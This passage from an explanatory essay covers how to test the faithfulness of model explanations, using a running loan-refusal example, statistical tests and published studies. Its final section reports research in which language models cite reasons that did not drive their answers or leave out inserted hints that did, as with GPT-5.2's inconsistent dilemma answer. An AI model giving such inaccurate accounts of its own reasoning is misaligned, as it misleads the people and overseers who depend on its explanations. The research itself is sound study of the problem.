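where *σ* is the standard deviation of a feature's contributions across orders. History's contributions are 0 or 4 with equal probability, so their standard deviation is 2, and for the inquiries it is 0. The gap is 0.5. Setting *z* to 1.96 gives each interacting factor roughly a 2.5% chance of overtaking the inquiries, or 5% in total, and requires (1.96/0.5)² × 4 ≈ 62 orders. For 1% in total, *z* is 2.58 and the answer is 107. Both figures rest on a normal approximation and are slightly too low, so Goldwasser and Hooker's suggestion of adding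 a buffer of about 10% is sensible.

The formula needs to change when features share the same sampled orders, as they do in most efficient software. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) takes the difference between the two features' contributions in each order, then calculates the standard error of those differences. For history and utilisation, the difference is always +4 or −4, with a standard deviation of 4. Treating the two as independent would give 2.8, which greatly understates the uncertainty. Their true values are also tied at 2, so no number of orders can separate them. If the notice had room for three reasons, sampling would choose the third at random.

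In practice the lender doesn't know the gap in advance and may keep sampling until the ranking looks significant. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that this inflates the error rate, since every look at the data is another chance of a false positive. They offer two remedies, a sequential test that stays valid whenever the sampling stops and a procedure that discards the samples for a pair of features after each failed test and draws new ones. They also checked how often ordinary Shapley rankings are secure, using neural networks trained on five datasets. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they could not verify even the top-ranked feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the cases.

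A guarantee that assumes nothing about the variance requires far more sampled orders. A bound in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) would require about 14,700 to keep the combined error of the four loan values below 0.5 with 95% confidence, although only 24 different orders exist.

SHAP has a second source of sampling error because it also averages over a sample of reference cases. *The Explanation Game* (2019) derives a confidence interval that accounts for both sources. Such an interval describes how precisely the software has computed an attribution, so it can be very narrow even when the attribution uses the wrong reference cases.

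### Explanations that ought to fail

A raw faithfulness score means little without a worthless explanation's score for comparison. The loan has six possible two-reason notices, and their average comprehensiveness is 6.1. The lender's notice scores 5.5, which is worse than a randomly picked notice would score on average. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the average is also 6.1, and the lender's notice scores 4, the best of the six. This is weak evidence for the lender's method, because a random choice would pick the best notice one time in six, so a method has to be tested on many cases.

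Random explanations are also an easy baseline to beat. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) compared four attribution methods for images with random orderings of the pixels and with an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the model. On one measure, the *least* important pixels are removed first, and a method does better if the classifier's score falls slowly. The edge detector was one of the two best methods on this measure, while SHAP did worse than random. Edge detectors give low importance to large blocks of a single colour, and replacing those with an average colour removes little that a classifier needs. A lender could build a similar baseline by always naming the factors on which the applicant is most unusual, regardless of how the model uses them.

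*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses a more targeted control. Its measure turns each explanation into a predictor of the model's output. That predictor might do well just because the feature values carry information, so the test shuffles the effects that the explanation assigns to different values of a feature. This keeps the sizes of the effects but removes the link between value and effect. After shuffling, the predictions were worse than guessing the model's average output, so the measure depended on the explanation's content. The size of the drop is not a good way to rank methods, however, because shuffling worsens predictions more when a method states larger effects.

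### Randomising the model

Another control changes the model but keeps the explanation method the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers (the numbers a network learns in training) with random ones, starting at the output end and working back. An explanation that depends on what the model learned should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared the resulting explanations with those for a network trained on the correct labels.

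Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant discards negative signals on the way back through the network and produces much cleaner pictures, but its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was random. Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, another popular method, a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random. But when the comparison took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the output, the correlation between the maps fell to zero almost immediately.

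These tests became standard, but later work has weakened the conclusions people drew from them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounded the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it, even if the trained network's map is correct. They designed tasks that avoid this, for instance by adding a shape to the picture and training one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each trained network, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network.

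*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes a more damaging objection to using the test for ranking. The test gives explanations higher scores the more they change when the network is randomised, so a map of random noise gets a nearly perfect score. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the randomised network won't either, and a faithful explanation should still ignore the lake. In the paper's occlusion tests, which cover parts of the image and record the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, even though plain gradients had scored higher under randomisation.

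The basic idea holds despite these objections. If a lender retrained its model on shuffled repayment records and the letters stayed the same, the letters would not describe the model. Sarpong and Commey treat both checks as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right as long as the task is one where the explanations should differ.

### Data with a known answer

Researchers can also build a case where they know what the explanation should be. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes circles, squares and triangles onto busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Since the background has nothing to do with the class, any highlighting of it counts as an error.

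This relies on the trained model using the shapes as intended. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model, and only the features that influence the model matter for faithfulness. Suppose that in a generated loan dataset, every applicant with a delinquency also has many inquiries, and both raise the risk of default. A model that looks only at delinquencies can be perfectly accurate. An explanation of that model that gives inquiries zero importance is faithful, but a test based on how the data were generated would mark it wrong.

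Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *AttributionLab* that this happens. They made images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training images while using only the objects at the edge. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that generates such tests for time series, acknowledges the same risk.

Zhang and colleagues designed the model as well, setting every weight by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports which colour is most common. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it resembles an ordinary small image classifier. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but gave neighbouring pixels of similar colour opposite signs, although the network counts them equally. *XAI-Units* likewise pairs each of its artificial tabular datasets with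 a handmade model.

Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, because the model can't be the cause of the failure. Passing is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because it may still fail on models that work differently. Zhang and colleagues designed the network so that every relevant pixel has the same effect, which leaves little room for the kind of dispute over the correct attribution that the loan example raises. When factors interact, the correct attribution is open to dispute even in a handmade model.

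### Comparing two methods on 300 refusals

Suppose a lender wants to know whether Shapley values or LIME produces more faithful notices. For each of 300 refused applicants, it generates a two-reason notice with each method and computes the comprehensiveness of both notices. The Shapley notices score 0.12 higher on average, in log-odds. (These figures are invented.)

The comparison should be paired, meaning that the lender analyzes the difference between the two methods' scores for each applicant. Some refusals are far more clear-cut than others, so comprehensiveness might have a standard deviation of 3 across applicants for either method. If the lender treated the scores as two unrelated groups, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.24, twice an advantage of 0.12. But both methods tend to score high on the same applicants, so the differences vary less.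 If they have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.9/√300, or 0.052.

The null hypothesis is that the labels "Shapley" and "LIME" are interchangeable within each applicant, so that every difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. A permutation test applies this directly. The lender flips the sign of each difference at random, recomputes the average, and repeats this *B* times. The p-value is

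$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled averages at least as far from zero as the real one}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 219 of 9,999 shuffled averages are at least as far from zero as 0.12, then *p* = 220/10,000 = 0.022. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real result as one of the possible arrangements. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) explains that this makes the test valid for any number of shuffles, as long as the real and shuffled results are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. More shuffles allow smaller p-values.

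To estimate the size of the advantage, which the p-value doesn't measure, the lender can use a bootstrap. It draws 300 applicants from the sample with replacement, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results would run from about 0.02 to 0.22. Even 0.22 is small compared with the typical comprehensiveness of a notice, which is 5.5 in the loan example, so the lender might reasonably choose between the methods based on cost.

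Most evaluations report several measures, which makes a false positive more likely. With four independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Holm's correction limits this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

| Measure | Better method | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
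|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | LIME | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Comprehensiveness | Shapley values | 0.022 | 0.0167 | No |
| Insertion curve | LIME | 0.09 | (stopped) | No |
| Infidelity | Shapley values | 0.41 | (stopped) | No |

A lender that had looked only at comprehensiveness would have concluded that Shapley values performed best. The correction removes that result, but it doesn't show whether sufficiency is the right measure. That depends on what the notice is for, so it is better to choose one main measure to fit that purpose before seeing any results.

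LIME gives slightly different answers each time it runs, so the lender should run it with several seeds and average the results for each applicant. With 300 applicants and ten seeds, the sample size is still 300, not 3,000. Retraining the model with another seed could also reverse the comparison. This matters to a researcher who claims that one method is generally better, but not to a lender choosing a method for the model it already uses. If the researcher retrains the model ten times and Shapley values do better on eight of the ten, a sign test gives *p* = 0.11, however many applicants there are. Retraining on the same data also doesn't show whether the result would hold for another lender.

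### Null models and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI has the same weakness, and proposes also running each analysis on randomised versions of the network. The p-value formula above applies, with randomised networks in place of shuffled averages. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

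The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. On 1,000 film reviews, probes could tell positive from negative sentiment much better than chance at every layer of the language model BERT. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised copies. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the randomised copies. In a third experiment, probes were used to read the locations of places from the activity of a small language model, Pythia-160m. The later layers gave better results than the randomised versions, though the raw word representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location.

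A random network passes on much of the information already in the words, so comparing a trained network with it measures only what training added. These results therefore don't show that the trained layers lack the information. Researchers can isolate other effects by randomising only some layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained network, and the paper recommends that they report which null model they chose.

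This test can fail a perfect feature attribution method. The paper suggests using the correlation between the attributions and the real effects of interventions as the test statistic. For a model that simply adds up its weighted inputs, Shapley values predict the effect of every removal exactly, whatever the weights are. The correlation is therefore 1 for the trained model and every randomised copy, so the p-value is 1. Comparison with a randomised model suits claims about what a model has learned, but a random explanation of the same model is a better null for testing whether an explanation is faithful to that model.

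Other recent work accounts for selection that takes place before a test. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searched many internal features of a language model for the one whose activity differed most between two groups of inputs. The largest difference was 31.55. To see how large a difference this search would find by chance, the paper shuffled the group labels 200 times and took the largest difference each time. These differences averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats the whole pipeline in each of 99 shuffled trials, including calculating attributions and shortlisting 192 model components. A lender that tried 16 explanation techniques and kept the best would also need to account for selection, and could do so more easily by testing the chosen technique on new applicants.

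Tests also exist for single explanations. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) gradually changes one property of an image, such as the colour of a cat's fur, and records the model's output. Because a large average change isn't necessarily systematic, it then shuffles the pairing of colours and outputs 10,000 times to see whether the apparent effect could be chance. *AICO* (2025) tests a feature's role across a whole dataset. It masks the feature in each test case and counts how often the prediction gets worse. If the feature doesn't help, this should happen in at most about half the cases, so a binomial test applies. The count doesn't measure how much worse each prediction gets, so a feature that matters a great deal for a tenth of applicants could fail the test.

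### Testing the measures themselves

All of these tests assume that the faithfulness measure is reliable. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed methods from psychological testing to check whether such measures give consistent results. They used a network that classified small colour images with 86% accuracy, ranked the explanation methods separately on each of 10,000 test images, and compared the rankings as if each came from a different judge. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement between rankings, from 0 for chance to 1 for identical rankings, and values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The highest value for any version of any measure was 0.48 with the edge detector, which consistently ranked low, and 0.37 without it.

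Low agreement can mean that a measure is noisy, or that one method really is more faithful on some images and less on others, just as Shapley values and single-factor effects differ only for applicants whose factors interact. Either way, a method's average score is a poor guide to which explanation is more faithful in an individual applicant's case. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising alpha by changing how the model is trained, which may help a benchmark but doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

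Tomsett and colleagues also found that measures with the same purpose often disagreed. For SHAP explanations, the correlation between a score based on removing single pixels and one based on removing the most important pixels in sequence was 0.00. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which method ranked first. They studied only one network and one dataset, so the figures may not apply elsewhere, but they show that a measure's reliability can't be assumed without checking.

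*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) turned such checks into a procedure called MetaQuantus, which adds noise to the input or to the model's weights. If the noise is too slight to affect the prediction, a good measure should give similar scores and rank explanation methods in the same order. If it is strong enough to change the prediction, the scores should change and get worse. MetaQuantus averages these four results into a score from 0 to 1. On a large set of photographs, pixel flipping (a deletion curve for images) scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.48.

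The components are more informative than the total. Under slight noise, faithfulness correlation gave an explanation method the same rank as before only 33–34% of the time, about the same as ranking the three methods at random (33%). Pixel flipping did so 71–72% of the time. Another component, which is harder to interpret, measures how similar scores are before and after slight noise. It uses the average p-value of a Wilcoxon test, which checks for a systematic shift. Without a shift, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Both measures got about 0.5, which is roughly what a measure should get if slight noise doesn't systematically shift its scores, but the procedure treats it as halfway to perfect.

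*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) reports that measures become more reliable on this scale when researchers compare an explanation's score with that of its inverse. Shanklin and colleagues add that a reliable measure may still test for the wrong thing.

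## When several explanations fit the same decision

A lender can compute its explanations exactly, test them properly and still have several to choose from for the same loan refusal. A different explanation method or reference case may produce different reasons. The lender could also have built an equally accurate model that relies on different features.

### Three sources of conflicting reasons

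Methods can give different explanations of the same model because they measure different things. Shapley values put the delinquency and the inquiries at the top of the loan notice, while single-factor effects put credit history and utilisation there. Counterfactuals give three more explanations. With the cut-off at 6, the lender would have approved the applicant with a longer credit history, with lower utilisation, or with neither the delinquency nor the inquiries. All three counterfactuals are true, and they share no factors.

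With real data, there are far more explanations to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four attribution methods to one prediction of a person's income. Age had a large role in the SHAP explanation, while capital gains had the largest role in the explanation from DiCE, which uses counterfactuals. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual.

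Changing the reference case can change the explanation even when the method stays the same. Comparing the refused applicant with a different approved person replaced one of the two reasons in the loan notice. Bordt and colleagues produced a similar shift with SHAP on artificial data containing two groups of people. Using one group as the reference instead of both moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

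Suppose every past borrower with a delinquency also had several recent inquiries, and vice versa. One model could add 5.5 for the delinquency and nothing for the inquiries, and another could do the reverse. Each past borrower would get the same score from both models, so no accuracy test on those records could tell the models apart. Our applicant scores 9.5 under both, but the main reason is the delinquency in the first and the inquiries in the second. If the delinquency is an error in the file, correcting it leads to approval under the first model and changes nothing under the second.

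A Rashomon set is a group of models with nearly the same accuracy. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's error. Models in the set may reach different decisions about a person. They may also reach the same decision on different evidence, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls "decision-basis multiplicity". Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes records. The models were 71% and 74% accurate and agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP attributions could differ considerably even for patients who got the same prediction from both.

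Some researchers deal with this by combining the explanations of many models into one, with a margin of uncertainty. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) argues that they should first check whether the explanations cluster around a single answer. Averaging the two loan models' explanations would give 2.75 to the delinquency and 2.75 to the inquiries, which describes neither model.

Averaging is the wrong approach for a letter to an applicant because the lender used one particular model. An accurate letter is still accurate if another model is equally good, but the lender can't then claim that its data forced it to hold the delinquency against the applicant.

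### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. All but one thought the scores given to features were not comparable across methods.

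Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. When *k* is 2, that share is 0 for the loan's Shapley values and single-factor effects. They compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

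Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the second estimates how much the feature contributed, so much of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things, as it does for the loan.

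In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Judging by intuition favors plausible explanations, so people could reject an accurate explanation of a biased model for one they find more comfortable.

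The most quoted result is that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from 14 people. Half had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, 36% had no answer, and the other two people (14%) proposed measuring faithfulness. The more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had similar results. Of its 34 respondents, 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% cited rigorous research.

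*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Practitioners would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What nobody can infer from an attribution

A method's good mathematical properties don't necessarily settle which explanation to trust. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the properties people most often cite in favour of SHAP and integrated gradients don't make them reliable for a very common use.

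That use is predicting how the output would change if one feature moved a little from its actual value. Someone might look at the attribution for income, for example, and guess whether a slightly higher income would lower the predicted risk. The theorem says that no rule for guessing from the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss that ignores the model. Call one possible behaviour of the model the null hypothesis and another the alternative. Then

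$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

where specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the null hypothesis, of correctly keeping it, and sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the alternative, of correctly rejecting the null. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the contributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference cases. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution that its own effect would get alone.
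- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the reference cases lie outside the range the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the case with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

We can see why in a model that uses only income. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score of the reference cases. Two models can have the same two scores even if, around £30,000, risk falls with income in one and rises with income in the other. Their attributions are then identical, so nobody can use them to tell the models apart.

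The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the loan's factors, because they are either present or absent, but the same problem arises. In all three models below, the applicant scores 9.5, and history and utilisation each have a Shapley value of 2. The lender then discovers that the utilisation entry was a mistake.

| How history and utilisation count | Score after the correction | Decision (cut-off 6) |
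|---|---|---|
| 4 if both are bad | 5.5 | Approved |
| 2 for each that is bad | 7.5 | Refused |
| 4 if either is bad | 9.5 | Refused |

The theorem concerns the worst case over every model in the class, including models that nobody would train, so SHAP could still work well in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well attributions could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

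If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour. Gradients show how the output responds to sufficiently small changes. For other questions, the user can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten features and a limit on how steeply its output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. Checking one specific change takes a single run, so a lender has no reason to infer from a Shapley value whether lower utilisation would have led to approval.

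Reporting features in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features fail even for some simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

### When the two sides want different things

So far the lender has been trying to find the best explanation. Bordt and colleagues ask what happens when it would rather find a convenient one. Their argument has five premises:

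1. The person explaining a decision and the person asking about it often have opposed interests. A refused applicant may want to show that the lender discriminated, and the lender would prefer a decision that nobody can challenge.
2. An explanation helps the applicant contest the decision, or do better next time, only if it is correct.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for its output. Many methods, settings, reference cases and models are defensible, and they give different reasons.
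4. The lender makes all of these choices, so it can pick a plausible explanation that suits it.
5. An outside examiner can't show that the lender picked the wrong one, because no standard identifies the right one. And an examiner with enough access to check the explanations could test the model's decisions directly and ignore the explanations.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose when interests conflict, though they think the same methods are useful for debugging and research. Developers can also manipulate explanations deliberately, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

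The loan example supports the fourth premise. A lender with unreliable utilisation records could choose Shapley values and the original reference case, both respectable choices, and its explanation to this applicant would not mention utilisation. The first premise is only partly true, because a lender also loses business when it refuses a good customer over a clerical error. Bordt and colleagues observe that an explainer has more reason to be truthful in a long relationship than in a single exchange, and many loan refusals are single exchanges.

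The third premise is the weakest. Some explanations can be better than others even when none is uniquely correct, and Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable ones. A counterfactual is also either true or false of the model. But the lender can still choose which true statements to give, and that choice can do harm. An applicant who learns only that a longer credit history would have helped may wait years when correcting the utilisation entry would have been enough.

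The fifth premise fits regulators better than applicants. An examiner looking for discrimination across thousands of decisions may learn little from the letters. But an applicant can't run the model and wants to know which entry in their own file to check, and a test of average outcomes won't show that.

One reply is that the lender should fix its explanation method, settings and reference case in advance. This stops it from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant, but it could still choose a convenient procedure or model at the start.

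Bordt and colleagues favour another approach, which is to let outsiders test the system. An examiner who can submit invented applications can compare decisions across groups. One with access to the code and training data can also retrain the model under different settings. Even then, the developer has considerable leeway in choosing the data, features and settings, and the examiner may lack the staff and money to check a large team's work.

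The most radical reply is to use an interpretable model. If the lender's model is the one-line loan formula, anyone who has it can work out what any correction would do. The lender may lose little accuracy. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues got 74% accuracy from logistic regression, a fairly simple model, and 76% from a boosted tree, a much more complex one. Krishna and colleagues got 74% from logistic regression and 70% from a neural network. But that dataset has only 1,000 applicants, and a large lender with richer data might lose more accuracy.

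An interpretable model protects the applicant only if somebody outside the lender can see it. The lender can still choose among equally accurate interpretable models, and must decide which reasons fit in a short letter. Bordt and colleagues expected much of their criticism not to apply to interpretable models, but knew of no research that had tested them where interests conflict. The case for using one in lending still seems strong, because an outsider can check the lender's statements against the model.

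### From the model to the world

Even if the letter is correct that high utilisation raised the applicant's score, it doesn't follow that high utilisation makes people default. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) examines this inference in science, where researchers often explain an accurate model to learn about the thing it predicts. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Even perfect reliability and faithfulness wouldn't show that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes.

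For example, the model that relied on delinquencies and the one that relied on inquiries fit the lender's records equally well, and each could have a perfectly faithful explanation. But as accounts of why people default, the explanations contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, but even that requires something from outside the model, such as an established theory or the possibility of an experiment.

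A model may even rely on a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a reading of 140 might be a warning sign in a young patient but ordinary in an old one. A good model therefore uses age to adjust the reading. Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals can all give age a role, although the disease is equally common at every age. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains that age and disease become associated once blood pressure is known, so among patients with a reading of 140, the younger ones are more likely to be ill.

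Age is then a *suppressor variable*, one that improves predictions without being predictive itself, and it would mislead a doctor looking for causes. Using an interpretable model doesn't remove the problem. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that even the best possible linear model can give a suppressor a large weight, so a reader who sees the formula can draw the same wrong conclusion.

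The gap also affects advice. Haufe and colleagues warn that changing an input may change the model's output without changing the real outcome, just as treating a symptom may not cure the disease. An applicant who moves a debt to an account the lender can't see will have lower recorded utilisation and may get the loan, but will be no better able to repay it. The lender can truthfully say that lower utilisation would have led to approval. But it needs evidence about borrowers, as well as about its model, to say that lower utilisation would make the applicant a safer borrower.

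## Explanations written by language models

A lender can fill in a notice that lists two or four factors straight from a table, but many organisations now have a language model write the explanation instead. The way to check an explanation depends on where its text came from, and text from three different kinds of source can look the same.

In a self-explanation, the language model that made a decision also explains it. Suppose the lender has a language model read the whole file and answer "approve" or "refuse", and the model adds that it refused because of the missed payment. This explanation is a claim about what caused the model's answer, so it is false if the missed payment did not affect that answer.

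In a narrated attribution, a separate scoring model makes the decision, a method such as SHAP produces a table of numbers, and the language model only puts those numbers into words. The text is false if it misstates a value, a direction or the order of importance, which anyone with the table can check without running the scoring model. A text that reports the table accurately will still mislead readers if the table itself is misleading.

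Many language models write reasoning text before they answer. The model reads this text while producing the answer, so the text can influence the decision, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Treating the text as an explanation assumes that the answer depended on the steps and that the steps include whatever else mattered. A tester can check the first assumption by altering a step and letting the model continue, and the second by changing something in the input that is missing from the text.

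*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that self-explanations reflect introspection, because a model generates them by the same process as its answers and has no separate record of how it reached a decision. It also points out that asking for an explanation can change the answer. A lender should therefore test the exact prompt it uses in practice.

### Changing what the explanation cites

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the input that supposedly mattered. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-27B explained a short program. It wrote that a function called with 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. One possible explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 answers with those names, and in 1 of 30 when they were replaced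 with "a" and "b". Repeating the test matters because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single changed answer is weak evidence.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applied this kind of test to eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each model named its top three factors, and the researchers measured how often changing a factor changed the output (necessity) and how often keeping it while removing other information preserved the output (sufficiency). When the models gave recommendations as advisors, the rank correlation between the order in which they cited factors and the factors' measured influence was about 0.35 on either measure. In 58% of those responses, an uncited factor had more influence than the weakest cited one. The correlations were higher when the models monitored prompts, at 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency.

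An explanation can fail a necessity test and still be true. In the loan example, the lender would still refuse the applicant if only the delinquency or only the inquiries were removed, but not if both were. A tester should change the cited factors together as well as separately before calling an explanation false.

### Adding an influence

The opposite test inserts something into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Researchers were already doing this in 2023 with hints, such as a line in an exam question suggesting an answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the test formally. Let *I* be 1 if the insertion changes the decision and 0 otherwise, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. A faithful explanation has *M* = *I*, and the score for a dataset is the correlation between *M* and *I*.

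Suppose the lender adds "the applicant's brother is a customer" to 100 files. (These figures are invented.) The sentence changes 20 decisions. The model mentions the brother in 15 of those 20 explanations and in 10 of the other 80, so

$$\text{Corr}(I, M) = \frac{15 \times 70 - 5 \times 10}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 25 \times 75}} \approx 0.58$$

A model can't score well by mentioning the brother every time, because the correlation is undefined if *M* never varies. It is also undefined if the insertion never changes a decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted cues sway newer models less and less often, which leaves the test with little to measure.

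Good results on planted hints may not carry over to other influences. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They had more success training models to answer yes or no when asked whether a specific edit would change their behaviour than training them to write open-ended explanations. The open-ended explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

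### Predicting answers to altered cases

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from a test of prediction. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease. A second model, the predictor, saw the case and the answer, and guessed how the first model would answer a similar case that differed in at most two features. It then guessed again with the explanation in front of it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

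$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% counts as a gain of 25% because it removes a quarter of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, with gains from 11% to 37%. The results held when the predictors read the reasoning text instead.

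This shows that self-explanations carry information about behaviour, but most of that information may not depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with an unrelated model's explanation of the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The unrelated model's explanations therefore provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining benefit was consistent across all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, but that was a different task and larger models may differ.

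Averages also hide bad failures. In 5–15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

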